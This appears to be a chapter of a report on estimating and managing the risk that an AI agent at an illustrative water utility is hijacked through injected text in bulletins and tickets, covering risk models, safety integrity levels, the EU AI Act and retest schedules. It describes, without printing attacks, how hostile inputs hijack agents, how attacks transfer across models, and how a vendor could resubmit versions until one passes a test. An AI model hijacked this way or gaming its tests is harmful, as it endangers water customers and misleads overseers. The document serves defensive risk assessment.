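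The first variable in a small network for the utility might be whether the attacker knows the staff's routine, which the assessor considers 20% likely. Attackers who know the routine always strike at night, and other attackers do so half the time, so 60% of attacks come at night. In the drills, operators failed to contain 30% of the night hijacks and none of the daytime ones. If those rates hold, 18% of real hijacks will end in a loss of water, and the yearly estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.18. The original estimate was lower because only a third of the drills took place at night.

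The utility can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its likely causes. If a hijack causes a loss of water, the probability that the attacker knew the routine rises from 20% to 33%, so the utility might check on former staff and contractors first.

Experts supply many of the inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observations that depends on the expert's confidence. Suppose an engineer guessed before the drills that operators would fail to contain 30% of hijacks, and the assessor gave this guess the weight of 20 drills. The guess would count as six failures in 20 drills. Adding the six failures in 60 real drills would bring the estimate to 12 in 80, or 15%.

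The main weakness is that most of the probabilities are guesses, and a network needs one for every combination of states that matters. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning AI evaluation results into probabilities, and warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. Networks with only two states per node leave out partial successes, such as a hijack that cuts one of the two tank links. Someone also has to keep revising the network's structure as attacks change, which may be unrealistic for a utility with a small security team.

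### Adversarial risk analysis

The chain and the small network above both take the number of attacks as given. Adversarial risk analysis tries to predict that number from what attackers want. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to systems that include AI.

The defender first divides the system into blocks and estimates how likely an attack is to enter each block and spread to the next. The defender then models each attacker as someone who knows which defences are in place and picks the most rewarding target, which may be a different organisation. Since the defender doesn't know exactly what attackers value, the simulation draws those values at random many times and counts how often each target is the best choice. It uses these frequencies to generate attacks over a year,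 follows each one through the blocks and adds up the losses. The defender repeats this for every affordable set of defences.

In their main example, a company rents out self-driving cars and faces a terrorist group and a criminal gang, either of which might attack one of two competitors instead. Twelve combinations of defences and insurance met the company's constraints, including a budget of €3,400. The best one cost €2,300 and combined basic insurance with a more robust AI module and a package of patching, intrusion detection and scanning. With that insurance but no new defences, the company had a 5% chance of losing more than €1.32 million in a year. The best combination lowered that threshold to about €59,500. The second-best combination cost €650 more and had almost twice the expected loss.

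The 95% reduction for only €2,300 depends on the values that Camacho and colleagues chose for how well each defence works. They found that the best choice stayed the same across a wide range of attitudes to risk, but that doesn't test whether they modelled the attackers' goals correctly. They admit that the framework is "rather technical" and takes intensive modelling, but they think the stakes justify the effort. They also criticise the risk matrices common in AI risk analysis for their well-known shortcomings.

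A utility can use the main idea without the full simulation. Suppose a filter cuts the success rate of hostile bulletins from 0.5% to 0.05%. With the number of attacks unchanged, the estimate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 events a year. But if hostile tickets succeed 0.3% of the time, attackers who can get a staff account will switch to tickets. If every attacker switches, the estimate is 0.06, so the filter removes 40% of the risk, not 90%.

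### The dispute over likelihood

All these methods need an estimate of likelihood, and Khlaaf doubts that anyone can provide one for AI. Even ordinary software lacks the measured rates of random failure that engineers have for hardware. Khlaaf argues that the scale and unpredictability of machine-learning models make the problem worse, so that new kinds of failure "cannot be quantified" the way failures of control equipment have been. Her own framework uses a hazard risk index, which requires a likelihood, but she leaves how to estimate it outside the scope of her paper.

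The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI specialists, takes a milder position. It calls quantitative risk assessment for AI "an important open area" and warns that methods from the insurance industry can miss harms that arise when several risks interact. Probabilistic risk assessment is common in the nuclear and aerospace industries, but AI developers don't yet use it widely.

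Attackers make the risk harder to estimate because they respond to what they find. Srivastava argues that the probability of an attempt changes with the system and its controls, so test results hold only for the version tested and the level of effort the testers made. A year without attacks on the utility's agent might mean only that no attacker knew it could edit the firewall. Past frequencies are a better guide to the failures of a pump, because its chance of breaking doesn't depend on what people know about it.

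Because of these objections, 0.1 events a year shouldn't be quoted as a fact, but options can still be compared. Suppose the utility is choosing between a filter for bulletins and removing the agent's access to the configuration server, which would leave one tank link beyond its reach. The filter stops 80% of today's attacks, but a better attacker can get past it. Removing the access cuts the share of hijacks that aren't contained by 80%, whoever the attacker is. The table gives the expected harmful events per year.

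| Option | Today's attacks | Better attacker | All attacks at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Filter bulletins | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Remove access to the configuration server | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Removing the access is at least as good as the filter in every column and much better in one. If there were 2,000 hostile inputs a year instead of 200, every figure would be ten times higher but the ranking would stay the same, so the managers can choose between the two without agreeing on how many attacks to expect.

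Knowing where an estimate's uncertainty comes from can also help testers decide what to measure next. In the simulation with a 95% range of 0.007 to 1.4, more than half of the uncertainty came from the success rate. If the testers ran 1,530 different scenarios once each and again found a rate of 0.5%, the range would shrink to about 0.015 to 0.67. If the utility instead staged enough drills to know the uncontained share to within a factor of 1.5, the range would still be about 0.009 to 1.1. The new scenarios would be more useful than the drills, especially if a stronger team of attackers wrote them.

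Murray and colleagues add that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, someone can look for the error. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove. Numbers also help locate disagreements. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may discover that one expects five attacks a year and the other 500.

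Khlaaf's objection still applies when the managers need an absolute figure. The most risk they are willing to accept may fall well within a range of 0.007 to 1.4, and a ranking doesn't show whether the best option is good enough. The ranking can also be wrong if the assessor leaves out a scenario. If staff need the agent's access to the configuration server to restore remote sites quickly after a flood, a fourth column for floods might favour the filter.

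### Failures that happen together

Suppose the utility adds an automatic shutdown to back up its operators. The operators fail to contain 10% of hijacks, and the shutdown fails in 20%. If the two are independent, both fail in 2% of cases, and the yearly estimate falls from 0.1 to 0.02. But if they rely on the same alarm feed, an attack that disables the feed defeats both. Without evidence of independence, the assessor can say only that both will fail in between 0% and 10% of cases. At the upper bound, the shutdown adds no protection. Srivastava recommends using such bounds unless a test with both safeguards degraded shows that they fail separately.

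The same problem exists between utilities. Suppose twenty of them run agents on one vendor's model, and each expects an average of 0.1 water outages a year, each affecting one district. Together they expect two a year, however closely their failures are linked. If the failures are independent, one or two districts lose water in a typical year, and neighbouring utilities can send tankers and repair crews. If every failure comes from an attack that works on all twenty agents, there are no outages in about nine years out of ten, and in the other year twenty districts lose water in the same week.

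Each utility's own calculation gives the same 0.1 in both cases. But the loss per event is much larger when the failures coincide, because no neighbour has tankers to spare, and an outage that would otherwise last six hours could last for days. The total harm is then more than twenty times that of a single outage, so adding up the twenty utilities' separate estimates would understate it.

Using different vendors would help, but perhaps less than utilities might hope. In the hijacking competition, the largest family of near-identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found worked on nine of the 13 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Attackers can also copy such attacks from one another, so they don't need to discover them separately for each utility.

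Some shared failures can happen without an attacker. The vendor might release an update that makes every agent misread the same type of ticket, or its servers might go down during a regional flood. Utilities often schedule maintenance so that two pumps are never out of service together, but they don't control when the vendor updates the model. They could ask the vendor to release updates to a few customers at a time, which would give the others a chance to stop a bad update.

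A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause as one node, such as "a new attack works on this model", connected to every utility that uses the model. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier research that used such networks to study how a small failure in an industrial plant can spread from unit to unit. The shared node's probability is hard to estimate because there is no record of an attack taking down twenty utilities at once.

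Srivastava's alternative is a stress scenario, in which an organisation checks whether it could withstand a severe but plausible event, without assigning the event a probability. A regulator could ask all twenty utilities to plan for losing their agents and both tank links on the same night. If their plans all depend on the same twelve tankers, the regulator has found a serious problem without estimating how likely such a night is.

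## Deciding whether to deploy and when to test again

The illustrative utility can expect about 0.1 losses of water a year from hijacks, with a plausible range of 0.007 to 1.4. Its managers can't judge whether that is low enough until someone decides how many losses are acceptable.

### Comparing the estimate with a limit

The limit should be set before the tests, because a manager who has already paid for the agent and then sees an estimate of 0.1 will be tempted to decide that 0.2 would be fine. Suppose the managers and a regulator agree in advance on a limit of 0.05 losses of water a year from hijacks, or one every 20 years.

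They should compare this limit with the pessimistic end of the range, 1.4, not the best estimate. Otherwise customers bear the risk of a test that was too small. The drawback is that a safe agent can fail. In the hijack tests, 0.5% of attacks succeeded, which is under the utility's separate 1% limit on hijacks, but the true rate could have been as high as 3.4%. The agent therefore fails, and the utility's rule requires an operator to approve its firewall changes until it passes a larger test.

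The number of runs also has to be fixed in advance. An agent with a true hijack rate of exactly 1% has about a 2.5% chance of passing one test by luck, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one test in ten. A vendor could exploit this by submitting ten slightly different versions and selling one that passed.

The managers have four options:

- *Accept* the agent as it is. This requires the whole range to be below 0.05, so it is out of the question here.
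- *Restrict its permissions.* Removing its access to the configuration server cuts the uncontained share by 80%, which lowers the pessimistic end from 1.4 to 0.28. That is still too high.
- *Add containment.* A float switch wired directly to the pumps could refill the tank whenever the water gets low. If the switch fails at most once in 100 times, the pessimistic end falls from 1.4 to 0.014, and the agent passes.
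- *Refuse* to let the agent change anything. It could still give advice.

The float switch gets this much credit only if it works independently of whatever defeated the operators.

One objection to a fixed limit is that it could rule out an agent that causes fewer losses than people do. If the utility's engineers used to cause 0.2 losses a year, a limit of 0.05 could exclude an agent that would have halved them. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance as a yardstick for safety-critical AI because AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures. That is a good reason to test for those failures separately, but customers who lose their water are unlikely to care whether a person or an agent caused it. It seems legitimate for managers to consider the engineers' record when choosing the limit,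 but not to use it to excuse an agent that has already failed to meet that limit.

### What safety engineers would ask for

Safety engineers have a formal version of this procedure. After a hazard analysis, they assign a protective function, such as the float switch, to each hazard that needs reducing. The function then gets a target Safety Integrity Level (SIL), which sets a maximum *probability of failure on demand*, meaning the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Khlaaf and West give the usual levels:

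| Level | Maximum probability of failure on demand | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

The float switch only just reaches SIL 2. The operators failed to contain 10% of staged hijacks, and a pessimistic estimate of their failure rate is 20%, so the utility couldn't claim even SIL 1 for them.

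Engineers can measure how often a switch sticks, but software has no comparable failure rate. Khlaaf explains that under standards such as IEC 61508, developers instead earn a safety level for their software by how they build and check it, with higher levels requiring more rigorous methods. Many of those methods don't work on a language model, so most of the evidence has to come from testing.

In the hijack tests, 300 independent tries without a success were enough to show that the success rate was below about 1%. By the same rule, testers who want to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the threshold for SIL 3, need about 3,000 independent demands with no failures. If they see one failure, they need about 4,740 demands in total. For SIL 4, they need about 30,000 with no failures. If they run each scenario 20 times and the correlation is 0.3, as earlier, they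 need about 20,000 runs to match 3,000 independent demands.

A computer can get through 20,000 runs. The main obstacle is that the calculation assumes future demands will resemble the tested ones. Leaks and dry weather put demands on the float switch regardless of the one water level at which it sticks, whereas an attacker searches for the input that causes a failure. Suppose one wording in a million hijacks the agent every time. Testers who try 3,000 random wordings have a 99.7% chance of missing it, in which case the agent will appear to qualify for SIL 3. An attacker who finds that wording will still succeed on every attempt.

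No number of random tests can therefore justify an integrity level against an attacker. The utility should claim integrity levels only for parts that an attacker's text can't influence. A float switch takes no text input, so it keeps its integrity level whatever the bulletins contain, provided the agent can't change its settings.

The method works better for accidents because the people who write ordinary tickets aren't trying to fool the agent. At 300 tickets a week, the utility can collect 3,000 in ten weeks and replay them. The example agent wrongly blocks legitimate traffic on two tickets in every 1,000, so it would very probably fail this test if the requirement were at most one in 1,000.

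### Who should set the limit

The assessor can calculate home-hours but can't decide which losses matter most. Cutting off 5,000 homes for six hours and cutting off 30 homes for about six weeks both result in 30,000 lost home-hours. Most people presumably wouldn't consider these equally bad, and probability theory doesn't determine which is worse.

Khlaaf and West draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, to address this problem. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should quantify a risk and then leave the decision to others. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper bound of about one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the risks people accept in routine life.

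According to Khlaaf and West, AI developers now set their own risk limits, a job Starr wanted to keep from experts. They criticise documents such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. In established practice, a *safety case* is a structured argument that a system meets a limit someone else has already set. Khlaaf and West object that DeepMind uses safety cases to set the limit. Other developers claim, for example, that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but give no number and don't define catastrophe. Officials who recognise the terms may assume that a product meets the standards they usually refer to. Khlaaf and West worry most about defence, but they note that military and civilian safety standards influence each other, so a weak limit in one can spread to the other.

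Their criticism of the missing numbers is convincing, but they don't propose a number themselves, and they concede that agreeing on one can take years or decades. Developers' frameworks also mostly address whether a model is too dangerous to release. Even with a perfect answer to that question, a utility wouldn't know whether to give the model a firewall account.

There is also a case for letting operators set the limit. They know their own plants, and a single national figure could be needlessly strict for a town with three linked tanks but too lax for one whose hospital depends on a single tank. Attacks may also change faster than a regulator can revise its rules. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend starting with a type of framework that lists the outcomes an organisation must achieve and lets the organisation choose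 the measures. They write mainly for AI developers and don't argue for operator discretion as such, but this type of framework relies on discretion. They expect it to give some protection against unknown threats, even as technology changes, but admit that it can be hard to tell whether the chosen measures cover enough threats.

A utility with full discretion over deployment saves on wages, but its customers lose their water if the system fails. It would be sensible for a public body to limit the loss and for the utility to decide how to stay within that limit. A public body can also allow for failures that hit many utilities at once. The assessor would report the range, and the vendor would supply evidence but have no say over the limit.

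### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the EU AI Act's legal requirements for "high-risk" systems. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the Act does not quantify, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, which describes agent hijacking well. Where appropriate, the protections must cover inputs designed to make the model err and tampering with training data.

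A utility can't determine from the article whether a 3% hijack rate is appropriate. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say researchers have largely neglected.

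The duties for critical infrastructure were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already in service by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives a private utility a reason to install its agent before December 2027. It is unclear whether a new model from the vendor would count as a significant design change.

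It is also unclear whether the Act would cover the illustrative agent. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions: the system must be a "safety component", it must serve the operation of infrastructure such as a water supply, and the government must have designated the operator as a critical entity. The draft counts an AI pressure sensor in a water system as high-risk. It excludes systems used only for cybersecurity, as well as ticket management and network optimisation for digital infrastructure, which is close to what the agent does. Under the July regulation, however, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its only purpose is automation. An agent that can cut off chlorine readings might well meet that description. The approval rule for controller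 orders wouldn't exempt it because, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes, human involvement doesn't rule out high-risk status under the draft guidelines.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, which is normally the vendor. But a utility that turns a general-purpose agent into a high-risk system can become the provider. The vendor must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The utility should check for that restriction before it signs the contract.

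### Why a test result expires

A test result applies only to the version of the system and the attacks that the testers tried. A new model, edited standing instructions, an extra tool or bulletins in an unfamiliar format can each change the hijack rate.

The rate can also change when the utility has changed nothing, as it did for Claude Opus 5 when Gray Swan built a stronger automated attacker. The utility's records won't show this kind of change, so retesting only after updates isn't enough. Ee and colleagues recommend that CISA reassess the effects of advanced AI on the most vulnerable national functions at least every one to two years. That interval may suit a national review, but the model behind a utility's agent could change several times in that period.

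### NIST's proof about fixed defences

NIST bases its case for continuous monitoring on the mathematical proof that it announced in June 2026. The proof's author is Apostol Vassilev, who also led the work on NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks. The argument in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which a journal published in May 2026, starts from three premises:

- An organisation has a policy that bans some prompts. There are infinitely many banned prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
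- The organisation's guardrails amount to a fixed program, called a checker. The checker accepts a statement only when it receives a proof that it can verify.
- Prompts can be of any length, and computing power is unlimited.

The statement "no program of n bits or fewer can output prompt x" is true of infinitely many banned prompts, because only finitely many programs are that short and each outputs at most one prompt.

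A program could search through every banned prompt and every possible proof, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The program has to contain the number n, but writing n takes few bits (20 if n is a million). The rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it printed a prompt, a short program would have produced something that no short program can produce. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement, even though the statement is true of infinitely many banned prompts. This argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

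A further theorem drops the third premise and covers real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. Vassilev reaches the same result and adds that this limit is so large that nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt.

NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against adversarial prompts, but the theorem alone doesn't quite establish this. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that rejected every prompt couldn't verify that statement either, yet it would block every attack. The conclusion also requires the premise that a useful system has to accept open-ended language, in which people can always disguise a harmful request. Vassilev supports this premise with examples such as "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could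 come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. The hijacking tests support it too, so NIST's conclusion is very plausible for any agent that reads free text, though much of the support comes from experience rather than the theorem.

The proof also doesn't measure how vulnerable a particular agent is. It contains no attack, success rate or estimate of how long an attacker would need. It is equally compatible with an agent that attackers hijack in 0.1% of attempts and one that they hijack in 90%. It doesn't show that limits on permissions must fail either, although Vassilev defines guardrails broadly enough to include safety interlocks. An agent can't use an account it doesn't have, however a bulletin is worded.

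NIST's policy is based on the idea that defenders can make attacks harder but can't rule them out. It has three parts: red teams that constantly look for new attacks, updates that block what they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. This will be difficult when many utilities share a model, because an attacker can spread the cost of one discovery over all of them.

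### A retest schedule

The example utility could use two kinds of test. The *fixed regression set* contains 300 past tickets and 200 old attacks, including every attack that has ever worked. It runs automatically overnight. In the *fresh adaptive test*, people who didn't write the old attacks spend a week developing new ones against the current agent. The table shows when to run each.

| Trigger | Fixed set | Fresh adaptive test | Until the results arrive |
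|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor changes the model or its filters | Same day | Within two weeks | Operators approve every change |
| Staff edit the standing instructions | Before the edit goes live | At the next quarterly test | Keep the old instructions |
| Agent gets a new tool or permission | Before it goes live | Before it goes live, aimed at the new tool | Withhold the tool |
| Agent gets a new source of outside text | Before it goes live | Before it goes live, through that source | Leave the source disconnected |
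| Someone publishes a new type of attack | Within a week, with the attack added | Within two weeks if the attack works | Operators approve every change |
| Attacker hijacks the live agent | Same day | Within two weeks | Agent only gives advice |
| None of these | Monthly | Every three months | Permissions continue until the test is overdue |

If a test is overdue, the agent should automatically lose its permission to make changes. Otherwise staff will probably postpone the quarterly test whenever they are busy.

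A manager who tests an update only against the fixed set could wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. Suppose 40 attacks that used to work all fail after the vendor releases an update. The vendor may have trained the new model on those attacks. A new team then hijacks the agent in 12 of 400 new scenarios, or 3%. The 95% interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%, so even the lower end is above the utility's 1% limit.

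An agent can appear to improve on a fixed set of attacks when it hasn't. Testers add an attack to the set because it worked at least once, and some of those successes were luck. If the set has 40 attacks that each work half the time, about 20 will fail when testers rerun them once on an unchanged agent. Testers should therefore run each attack many times on both the old and new versions of the agent.

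Results from the fresh test are harder to compare over time because the testing team changes. If the rate falls from 3% to 1% between March and June, the agent may have become harder to hijack, or the June team may have been less skilled. Running June's attacks on March's version, if the vendor still offers it, would help show which. The fixed set also helps because its attacks stay the same. A small utility may not be able to afford a new team every quarter, but several customers of the same vendor could share one and then each check their own permissions.

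Between tests, the utility can compare live events with its estimate. If 200 hostile inputs arrive in a year and 0.5% succeed, it should expect about one hijack a year. The chance of two or more in any given month would be about 1 in 300. If two do occur in a month, the operators should remove the agent's permissions that day, because the estimate behind the decision to deploy is probably wrong.
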